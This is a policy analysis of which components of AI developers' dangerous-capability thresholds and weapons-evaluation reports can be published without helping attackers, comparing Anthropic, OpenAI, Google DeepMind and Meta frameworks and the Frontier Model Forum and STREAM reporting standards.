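# Which parts of a dangerous AI capability threshold can be published safely

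## The six parts of a threshold and what it means for publication to give uplift

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a water supply. A capability threshold is a level of such ability, stated in advance by a developer or regulator, at which a model must have stronger safeguards. Publishing a threshold lets outsiders check whether the developer follows this rule. It may also help a would-be attacker, and how much it helps depends on which details are published.

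Developers set most thresholds themselves. The practice began in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish AI safety policies. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Under both, the developer still chooses the level.

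When a model crosses a threshold, its developer should respond in a way it has already described. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "if-then commitment". The usual responses are tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and limits on what the released model will do for its users. If those safeguards fall short, the developer may have to halt release or development. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had triggered early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

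### One threshold in six parts

A threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. Suppose a developer worried about attacks on electricity grids writes that a model crosses the threshold if it gives a small group without specialists a much better chance of blacking out a million people for a week. Few people have the expertise for such an attack today, and a model could supply it. To test this, the developer runs timed exercises on a simulated network, in which some volunteers have the model and others have only the internet. If the volunteers with the model succeed at least twice as often, the model has crossed the threshold. The developer does not name the equipment on the simulated network or the flaws that the exercises depend on.

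No company has published this threshold, but real ones divide in the same way, with some parts fuller than others.

| Part | What it covers | In the power-grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | The kind of harm | A cyberattack on a power grid |
| Actor class | Who would use the model, by skill, money and size | A small group without specialists |
| Severity level | How much harm the threshold should prevent | A week-long blackout for a million people |
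| Rationale | Why this ability, in these hands, would raise the risk | Expertise is scarce, and a model could supply it |
| Evaluation design | Type of test, comparison group, scoring, and the result that counts as crossing | Timed exercises on a simulated network, with and without the model; twice the success rate counts |
| Task specifics | The actual questions, materials, targets and steps | The particular equipment, its flaws and the steps that exploit them, which the developer keeps back |

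Separating the last two parts takes some judgement. "A simulated network" belongs to the design, while the maker and version of the control equipment are specifics. A note on the stage at which most volunteers got stuck could belong to either.

### Measuring what publication adds

In AI safety, "uplift" usually means an increase in what people can do because they have access to a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that anyone describing a trial of this effect name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the comparison. Publishing a document can give people uplift too, and a claim about it needs the same precision. Take a particular actor and a particular harm. Let *R* be the public record, and let *x* be an item that the developer is thinking of publishing. The uplift from *x* is

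$$U(x) = P(\text{success} \mid R, x) - P(\text{success} \mid R)$$

If the small group has one chance in a thousand of causing its blackout today, and three in a thousand after reading *x*, the uplift is 0.002.

The amount of uplift depends on the reader. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who have the skill to apply knowledge but not to discover it. A national cyber force could find a flaw in grid equipment unaided, so a published description adds little for it. A group without specialists might be unable to use a terse description but gain a great deal from worked steps, because the steps would replace the expert it lacks. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, count information that replaces a scarce resource as potentially among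 the most hazardous for this reason.

If *x* is already part of *R*, the two terms are equal and the uplift is zero. In practice it is almost zero, since an item can be public and still hard to find. Some evidence comes from a RAND Corporation study of how useful map data and aerial images, like those US agencies took offline after the attacks of September 2001, would be to an attacker. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) examined the 629 federal datasets that looked most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% seemed useful to an attacker, fewer than 1% seemed both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and none was essential. The researchers explained the low figures by noting that attackers have abundant information for choosing a target, but need detailed, current facts about layout, weak points and security to plan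 the strike, and those are scarce.

The percentages apply only to maps, but the two needs also apply to the invented threshold. Anyone can learn that power grids are vulnerable. In August 2003, the failure of one power line south of Cleveland, Ohio, spread until it affected about fifty million people. Details of the equipment and its flaws are planning information.

Developers could easily abuse this argument by claiming that their own document adds little to what others have published, or that a rival would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both excuses and say a publisher should ask which decision it wants the whole field to make. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an essay on biological research, is stricter. It argues that even citing an information hazard that is already public adds to a "tragedy of the commons" in which dangerous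 technical details become available to everyone. For thresholds, it seems sensible to include in *R* only what an actor could find now with modest effort. It is also often better to assess a practice as *x*, such as publishing the rationale for every biological threshold, than a single page.

The uplift from several documents also isn't the sum of the uplift from each one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models some cyberattacks as a chain of phases that must all succeed. The chance that the attack succeeds is then the product of the chances for each phase, given success in the phases before it. Suppose an attack has two phases and a group has a 1% chance at each, so its overall chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. A document that raises its chance at the first phase to 50% raises the overall chance to 0.5%, and so does a different document that does the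 same for the second phase. With both documents, the group has a 25% chance, fifty times its chance with either one alone.

Public facts do combine in this way. In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public information to map the US fibre-optic network and find its choke points. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, presume that terrorists would have liked to know where these were, and add that the same analysis pointed to cost-effective ways of making the network more robust. Lewis and colleagues compare such facts to the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. So a developer deciding whether to redact a passage has to read it alongside everything else that has been published, including its own earlier reports. For example, reporting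 that most volunteers stalled at one stage of the grid exercise may be harmless until somebody publishes a way through that stage.

### Information hazards in the six parts

The formula covers the chance that an attempt succeeds, but publication can also change how many people make the attempt. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information involved. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea from which a capable person can work out the details, and Bostrom notes that merely showing that something is possible can be enough to encourage imitators. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to particular facts, even if they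 are already public. An adversary has many ways of doing harm to choose from, and learning which of them the defenders fear most shortens the search.

Task specifics are data hazards almost by definition. They may also include what *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) calls product hazards, which are software that people can use directly for harm. In the grid example, any working attack script that the developer wrote to check that its exercises can be solved would be a product hazard. Products help people who have too little skill to use the data.

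The rationale is harder to classify. Stating that expertise is scarce doesn't give anyone a method, but a rationale that includes details of how a model could replace that expertise at one particular step might contain an idea hazard. Evaluation design is closest to Bostrom's template hazard, in which others copy a process. A group could in principle practice on similar timed exercises, though it would still have to build the network and find the flaws.

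Publishing the remaining three parts, the risk domain, actor class and severity level, could draw attention to a danger. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. They also report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. In both cases the harm came from naming the domain, which looks like the safest part of a threshold to publish. Laws and company policies already name biological and cyber attacks as dangers of AI, so one more threshold in either domain can add only a little attention, though Bostrom would say it adds some, since repetition makes an idea more salient. A threshold for a danger that nobody had yet discussed would need more thought.

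Secrecy also attracts attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues think that trying to make information secret at a late stage can be counterproductive, because the dispute draws attention to it. Both points are reasons to settle redactions before publishing a document.

### Three reasons for withholding

Helping attackers is only one reason to withhold part of a threshold. Publication can also make the test unreliable, because models learn from text on the web. A model that saw the questions in training may score well without having the ability they were meant to measure. Publication can also help rival developers, which Bostrom classes under competitiveness and intellectual property hazards.

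People often treat these reasons as one, partly because a single document can raise all of them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that detailed records of a company's internal tests might reveal facts about specific pathogens, weaknesses in safeguards, and the scaffolding, or supporting software, that the company builds around a model. But one reason can apply without the others. Publishing an exercise on a fictional network with fictional flaws wouldn't help anyone attack a real one, but it would still ruin the exercise as a test.

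Different kinds of sensitive material also call for different treatment. Material that would help attackers may have to stay secret for many years, with vetted outsiders reading it under supervision. A developer can release test questions once it has retired the test. It can share trade secrets with an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, although an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

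A company may also want to withhold a finding because it is embarrassing, which none of the three reasons covers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information from their reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether the redactions were material to the conclusions.

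### Four accountability questions

Outsiders ask whether a published threshold is in the right place, whether a model has crossed it, whether the promised response followed, and whether the developer moved the threshold for convenience.

To judge whether a threshold is in the right place, a reader needs the risk domain, the actor class, the severity level and especially the rationale. If the real obstacle to a grid attack were access to equipment, the invented threshold would target the wrong ability, and an engineer could see that from the rationale without knowing any specific flaw. Shapiro and Siegel describe how two outside researchers did this kind of work on a US border system that checked visitors' fingerprints. The researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade the system by reducing the quality of their prints, and that scanning more fingers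 from people with poor prints would improve it even if the terrorists knew how it worked. For AI, the information needed for such a review is often missing. Anterola and colleagues complain that companies have set thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on the evaluation design and the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. One threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, was fairly precise, but the company had not indicated how it would measure the acceleration. An outsider who knows the evaluation design can tell whether a reported score crosses the threshold. To judge whether the tasks were a fair measure, the outsider needs either the task specifics or an attestation, which is a public statement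 of what another outside party concluded after seeing them.

The six parts define only what triggers the promised response. Readers also need the promise, the date of the crossing and evidence of what the developer then did, none of which requires task specifics. Illinois relies partly on auditors for this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

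To detect whether a developer has moved a threshold for convenience, a reader needs dated versions of every part except the task specifics, and the reasons for each change. The evaluation design matters as much as the headline wording, because the developer in the example could raise the threshold by requiring three times the success rate instead of twice, without changing the sentence about blackouts. Changes in wording are easier to catch. Anterola and colleagues compared two versions of Anthropic's policy and found that the one from February 2026 had dropped cyberattacks as a category, after the earlier one had put off deciding on a threshold for them. The two versions show that the company made the change, but a reader would need the company's reasons to judge whether it did so for convenience.

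## The weapons thresholds that developers have published

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers existing kinds of weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to acquire and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic already applies the safeguards it lists for this threshold, including automatic filters and rewards for people who report ways around them.

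The upper threshold concerns new weapons. Anthropic considers the scarcity of human expertise the main barrier to developing them, and a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for that expertise. With the model, a well-resourced team could take a weapon from design to use without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Four footnotes clarify the vaguer terms.

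| Phrase or footnote | Part it discloses |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, non-novel or novel | Risk domain |
| People with undergraduate science degrees (lower threshold) | Actor class |
| A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes (footnote, upper threshold) | Actor class |
| "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" (lower threshold) | Severity level |
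| Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse (footnote, upper threshold) | Severity level |
| Scarce expertise is the main barrier, and a model could replace it (upper threshold) | Rationale |
| The specialists number in the hundreds (footnote, upper threshold) | Rationale |
| Comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 (footnote, upper threshold) | Evaluation design |
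| "Significantly help" (lower threshold) | Evaluation design: the result that counts, without a figure |
| The stages from design to dissemination (upper threshold) | Rationale, bordering on task specifics |

The footnote about specialists means that the model has to do the work of one person, not hundreds. The team could otherwise have hired that person only from a pool of some hundreds of people.

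The 2023 comparison matters because models improve in small steps. Without a fixed year, a developer could compare each model with the one before it and find little added danger each time, even as the total danger grew.

### Four developers side by side

Three other large developers have published comparable thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "critical capability level" and a lower "tracked capability level" for less severe harm. In the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to each, and asks how much a model would contribute to them.

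OpenAI's text dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks under the existing framework. No replacement seems to have appeared since. Anyone who kept the 2025 text can see that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, and apparently did not.

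| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Chemical and biological weapons, non-novel and novel | Biological and chemical threats, known (High) and novel (mainly Critical) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel |
| Actor class | People with undergraduate science degrees; a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Novices with basic relevant training (High); experts, or a model working without people (Critical) | Actors with low to medium resources | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill |
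| Severity level | "Catastrophic"; for novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe scale"; "significant but not severe" for the tracked level | "Medium-impact" and "high-impact" weapons |
| Rationale | For novel weapons, expertise is scarce and a model could replace it | More frequent terrorism with known agents; few defences against novel ones | Some of these threats are hard to defend against | Short scenarios, with examples of the abilities that would enable them |
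| Evaluation design | For novel weapons, a 2023 baseline | For High, a baseline of 2021 tools; types of test and one outline example | A baseline without generative AI; "alert thresholds" without values | A baseline without general-purpose AI; types of test, but no fixed set |
| Task specifics | None | None | None; the threshold refers to undescribed "reference scenarios" | Withheld, apart from broad examples |

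The first three rows are fairly full, but some entries give critics more to dispute than others. OpenAI's figures for severe harm and Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 are definite enough for outsiders to challenge. The phrase "severe scale" is much less definite. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any legal definition, which leaves the severity of its lower threshold open to interpretation.

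Precise wording in one part of a threshold can also hide vagueness in another. OpenAI's definition of its High level describes the novices and the baseline quite carefully, and requires that the model "enables them to create" known threats. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The missing percentage is part of the evaluation design, because it sets the result that would count as crossing the threshold.

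Companies use different baselines, which changes how much a new model appears to add. Suppose a team's chance of success is 1% with the tools of 2021, 2% with the best models of 2023 and 4% with a new model. The new model adds three percentage points on a 2021 baseline and two on a 2023 baseline. A company that chooses a later baseline doesn't count the help that earlier models already gave.

Official secrecy can limit a nuclear weapons threshold before a developer starts writing it. Google DeepMind includes nuclear weapons in the same level as chemical and biological weapons. In 2025, OpenAI moved them from its main categories to a list of research areas, explaining that much of the necessary information is classified and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

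Outside reviewers have marked the frameworks down for leaving too much to the developer. Anthropic scored low on defining its thresholds quantitatively. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, welcomes the new tracked level but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A developer could address these criticisms by stating what share of novices it has in mind, or by letting an outsider check its judgement, without releasing dangerous information such as laboratory steps.

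### Why the tests are missing

None of these thresholds comes with a test that an outsider could run, or with the score that would count as crossing it. Anthropic says this is because the evaluation method is unsettled, and doesn't cite secrecy as a reason. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

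The policy's changelog supports this account. Until October 2024 Anthropic relied on tests specified in advance. It then replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of safeguards before its models reached that level.

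Other developers describe the same difficulty. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models a "nascent science" and has no fixed set of tests. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. As late as July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) proposed a framework for evaluating uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

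Developers do publish much of their evaluation design later, in each model's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) names its biological tests, including one on virology troubleshooting. The tests keep changing, so readers can't be sure from one model's card how the company will test the next. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), Turner found several unfamiliar tests, including one in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. OpenAI describes that test as exploratory.

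So Anthropic's explanation is believable, but it leaves the company free to choose a test after seeing what the model can do. Anthropic concedes part of this problem, writing that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It could publish a dated, provisional test and revise it openly. It has done something similar with its threshold for automated research, whose numerical criterion it has revised twice since February.

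Unsettled methods explain only some of the gaps in the table. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, as scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold, but its framework doesn't include them. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work in a similar way, and the company may change one after a model reaches it if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable. That may be sensible, since an early alert can be too sensitive, but outsiders who never saw the old value can't tell whether the company had a good reason to change it.

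Meta says it is withholding the full steps and tasks in its threat scenarios, and the full list of abilities a model would need, while it works out how to balance transparency against security. Most of this is details of specific tasks, where the case for withholding is strongest. The list of abilities is closer to the rationale for the threshold, and Meta gives some examples, such as doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant specialty.

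OpenAI also allows itself to withhold results. For major releases, it promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may provide these "redacted or summarized where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow redactions for other reasons too. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to mark what it has removed or explain each removal. Meta promises to explain its redactions as far as it safely can, and Anthropic promises to disclose whenever it has redacted something.

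Developers may still share with governments some of the material they withhold from the public. For its upper threshold, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. It might also share details of the evaluation design, which could let officials check a developer's claim that a model has crossed a threshold, a claim the public has to take on trust.

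### How Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold changed

Anthropic rewrote its upper threshold on May 26, in version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, a model crossed the threshold by significantly helping threat actors to acquire and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. The policy gave a moderately resourced team with expert backing as an example of such an actor. The lower threshold has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4.

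The rewrite narrowed the kind of help that counts, from any significant help to help that substitutes for scarce expertise. But it also brought more weapons within scope by lowering the severity level from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it.

A model might halve the time a team needs in the laboratory but be unable to replace the leading specialist. If the weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19, this model might have crossed the February threshold, but it wouldn't cross the July one. A model that could replace the specialist, for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19, would cross only the July threshold.

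In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the company's August report about its own models, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the narrowing. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. As Mowshowitz writes elsewhere in the commentary, an attacker may be stuck at only one or a few points, so a model could make a large difference by solving a particular problem without doing everything a leading specialist does. The lower severity level does not address this objection, because it changes which weapons count but leaves the kinds of help that count unchanged.

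More generally, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but argues that developers should need much stronger grounds for it than they do now, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

The only reason Anthropic gives in its changelog for the May rewrite is "to better track the threat model of concern". That is plausible, since the new text describes a route to harm and the old one mostly described an amount of help. But the company doesn't explain what the old wording tracked badly or mention that the severity level fell, whereas it devotes a full paragraph to its July revision of the automated-research threshold. An outsider judging whether the May change was convenient would want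 to know what Anthropic's biological tests were showing at the time, and whether any model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

Still, outsiders who had the old text could notice the change and argue about it from the published wording alone. Anthropic promises to record changes and to keep the current version of its policy on its website. It doesn't promise to keep earlier versions there, although version 3.0 is still online. Changes at other companies can be easier to miss. Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 without a press release and put a notice of its new tracked level in a post about the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

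### Whether the wording would help an attacker

Most of the published phrases would be of almost no help to an attacker. People planning an attack already know how much money and training they have, so they learn nothing from the actor class. Everyone knows how much damage COVID-19 did. The baseline year is useful for measuring a model and wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

The phrases that describe routes to a weapon need more care. OpenAI's example of a biological test lists five broad stages, from idea to release. Meta distinguishes between producing an agent that is already highly dangerous and upgrading a weaker one to match it. That distinction is closer to an idea hazard than anything in Anthropic's text, because it points to a second route. But Meta attributes this route to well-resourced, highly skilled groups, which are unlikely to need a company's policy to learn that it exists.

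The rationale Anthropic gives for its upper threshold is the strongest reason for worry. A group with plenty of money and no scientists among its leaders could read that expertise is the main barrier to a new weapon, that only hundreds of people have it, and that a leading AI company is preparing for models that could replace those experts. The group would then have a better idea of where to spend its money, and a reason to revive a project it had dismissed as impossible. In Bostrom's terms, this would be an attention hazard and perhaps a weak idea hazard.

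The uplift is probably still very small. The group would have to hire scientists in any case, and the first competent one could explain that expertise was the obstacle. Lewis and colleagues worry about information that replaces a scarce resource, whereas Anthropic's sentence only identifies the resource. An attacker who read all four frameworks would not gain much more. They would learn that AI might replace some experts and which kinds of group might benefit, but would have no recipe and no worked solution to any technical problem.

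The rationale becomes more useful to an attacker once a developer announces that a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anyone who has read the threshold and the announcement knows which model is worth stealing or tricking into helping. Most of that risk comes from the announcement, and a developer can reduce it by putting the stronger safeguards in place before announcing.

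## Two standards for reporting weapons tests

In 2025 two groups proposed standards for the model reports, or system cards, in which developers describe their tests. In March the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the details of biological tests by who should see them. In August McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which lists what an outsider needs to know to judge a biological or chemical test. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

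### The Forum's three tiers

Some of the information can be shared with anyone. More sensitive details go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other AI developers. The most sensitive details stay private, shared only with the people responsible for a model's safeguards, usually at the developer and sometimes in government. The Forum calls this approach precautionary and recommends a wider audience only where it is highly confident that this will create no information hazard or attention hazard.

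The table matches the Forum's entries to the six parts of a threshold. An asterisk means the tier may change with the test result.

| Forum's entry | Who sees it | Part of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research question; scientific domain | Public | Risk domain, and often actor class |
| High-level methods; full methods for public benchmarks; analysis methodology*; study limitations | Public | Evaluation design |
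| Participant profile | Public | Evaluation design; the participants stand in for the actor class |
| Task examples* | Public | Task specifics |
| Models tested*; key high-level findings*; public benchmark results | Public | None (these are results) |
| Fully specified threat models* | Trusted networks | Actor class, severity level, rationale and task specifics together |
| In-depth evaluation methods | Trusted networks | Evaluation design and task specifics |
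| High-level model enhancements* | Trusted networks | Evaluation design |
| Detailed analysis and interpretation of results* | Trusted networks | Rationale, mixed with results |
| Specific model vulnerabilities* | Private | None (these are results) |
| Training data; private datasets | Private | Task specifics |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. For benchmarks that anyone can download, the Forum wants the methods and results reported in full, which fits the point that repeating information that is already public adds almost no uplift. For other benchmarks, it wants one sample question, with details such as the virus's name removed.

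The list has no separate entry for the severity level, which appears only inside the threat model, and it doesn't cover the score that would count as crossing. Both matter for a threshold. The Forum was writing about test reports, and a company could put both in its safety policy instead, but most companies don't put the score there either.

### When the result changes the tier

Eight of the Forum's eighteen entries have an asterisk. Suppose a developer plans to publish the names of the models it tested, an example task and a summary of the scores. If the tests find nothing alarming, it publishes all three. If they show that one poorly protected model gives unusually good help with a weapon, the developer should withhold anything that would lead an attacker to that model.

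The Forum's advice is harder to follow when the model is already on the market. The Forum recommends naming such a model, because outside security experts could then help reduce the danger, but it also advises against publishing which model has a vulnerability that could significantly raise the risk of biological harm. A developer could satisfy both recommendations by fixing the vulnerability before naming the model.

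A developer may share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a period set in advance, such as twelve months. It may also tell trusted networks that some model is exploitable without naming the model or explaining how to exploit it.

Some experts think a developer that says its model lacks a dangerous ability should, by default, disclose more in every category than one that says its model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders need the details to check a reassuring claim, and a test that finds no ability gives an attacker less to exploit. The Forum notes that researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk if a model has crossed a threshold.

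That reasoning works better for some details than for others. The prompts that testers used on a weak model are of little use to an attacker, because they didn't produce anything dangerous, though they may not stay harmless, since someone could try them on next year's model. But a question that describes a hazardous laboratory procedure is just as hazardous however well the model answers it.

### What STREAM asks for

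McCaslin and colleagues drew up 28 criteria in six groups, with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What a report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would rule an ability in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what did the grading, and how far graders agreed |
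| Model elicitation | 3 | The versions of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods for drawing out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores for comparison, or the reason for their absence and a substitute |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

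A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a perfect description of a bad test would earn full marks and let readers see that the test was bad.

The threat model has to name at least the type of actor, the kind of misuse and the relevant abilities of the model. The sample text in STREAM describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a known dangerous pathogen. It adds that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such groups, so expert advice on them would be worrying. The sample covers the risk domain, the actor class and the rationale in two or three sentences.

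The next criterion is the score. In another invented example, science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test, and the developer decides in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than helping with a real experiment, so a model that does worse than undergraduates on the test very probably lacks the harder skill. A model could do well on the test and still give poor practical advice, so a score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of danger, and the developer would have to test further.

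McCaslin and colleagues also want one example question and answer from every test, with a note on whether the example is typical. In their own illustration, they hide the pathogen, the gene and the whole procedure. Readers can still see that the question requires a detailed protocol and is about average in difficulty, and that a good answer is hundreds of words long.

They ask what evidence would have reversed the overall conclusion and whether the developer recorded this beforehand. Their sample rule has five conditions, including an increase of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success rate and a majority vote by an expert panel for stronger safeguards. A model that meets three of the five moves up a risk level. The imaginary developer gives this rule to the British and American government testing institutes before running the tests, which makes it hard to change the threshold quietly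 afterwards.

### Disagreements about threat models and elicitation

The two standards are closer on threat models than their wording suggests. The Forum restricts "fully specified" threat models to trusted networks, and says that even there the most severe ones should stay mostly private, because a complete account could inform or attract an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues require a summary, because readers who don't know the threat can't tell whether a test measures it or which dangers the developer has failed to test for.

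Such a summary adds very little to the thresholds companies have already published. The main conflict is over the steps of an attack, such as which of six stages a test covers and why most groups fail at that stage. Those details would greatly improve the rationale but might be an idea hazard. The Forum would keep them from the public, while STREAM requires only a brief justification and lets the developer leave out sensitive details.

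The disagreement is sharper over elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, supporting software and extra training that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. The Forum calls these methods model enhancements and limits the details to trusted networks, because publishing them could help people misuse models and draw attention to dangerous abilities. It suggests that developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation or a general principle, such as giving the model tools. Many of the experts it consulted wanted full publication, but too few agreed for the Forum to put elicitation in the public tier.

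STREAM asks for much more. At minimum, a report must list the methods used for each test, including the style of prompting and any tools. For full marks, it must describe them in detail, including the limits on computing time, any training data and, if possible, sample prompts. McCaslin and colleagues want this information because a low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough.

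*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples from outside biology. Meta reported weak results on some cyberattack tests, and when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then allowed the model several attempts and reported about 0.72. These cases show that outsiders can't interpret a low score without knowing how the testers obtained it. Stein-Perlman chose them because they were bad, so they aren't evidence of how common the problem is.

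Much of what STREAM asks for would not help an attacker. Naming a public software package or a limit on computing time tells attackers nothing they couldn't work out for themselves. Someone could copy and use prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, but STREAM lets developers leave those out if they show them to a third party. The risk from publishing sample prompts and training data is somewhere in between, and developers may also want to protect them from competitors.

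The Forum also advises against publishing the in-depth methods of uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. STREAM's criteria don't yet cover these studies, but it provisionally advises disclosing as much of the task design as is feasible and safe. The difference matters because most companies define their lower thresholds by how much a model helps people. Uplift studies measure that directly, unlike benchmarks, which measure only what the model knows.

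### Letting a third party vouch for the details

When STREAM asks for hazardous information, a developer can leave it out without losing points. Its report must say that it gave the information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide an attestation. For example, a developer might report that it spent six weeks trying to get past its own safeguards, but withhold its descriptions of the methods that worked. An institute would read those descriptions and state publicly whether the effort was good enough.

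The public then relies on two organisations instead of one, and the value of this depends on what the second could see. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the circumstances of outside evaluations, recommends disclosing the auditors' identity, scope, methods and resources, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Without those facts, readers can't tell whether the auditors did more than a few hours of reading before giving their attestation.

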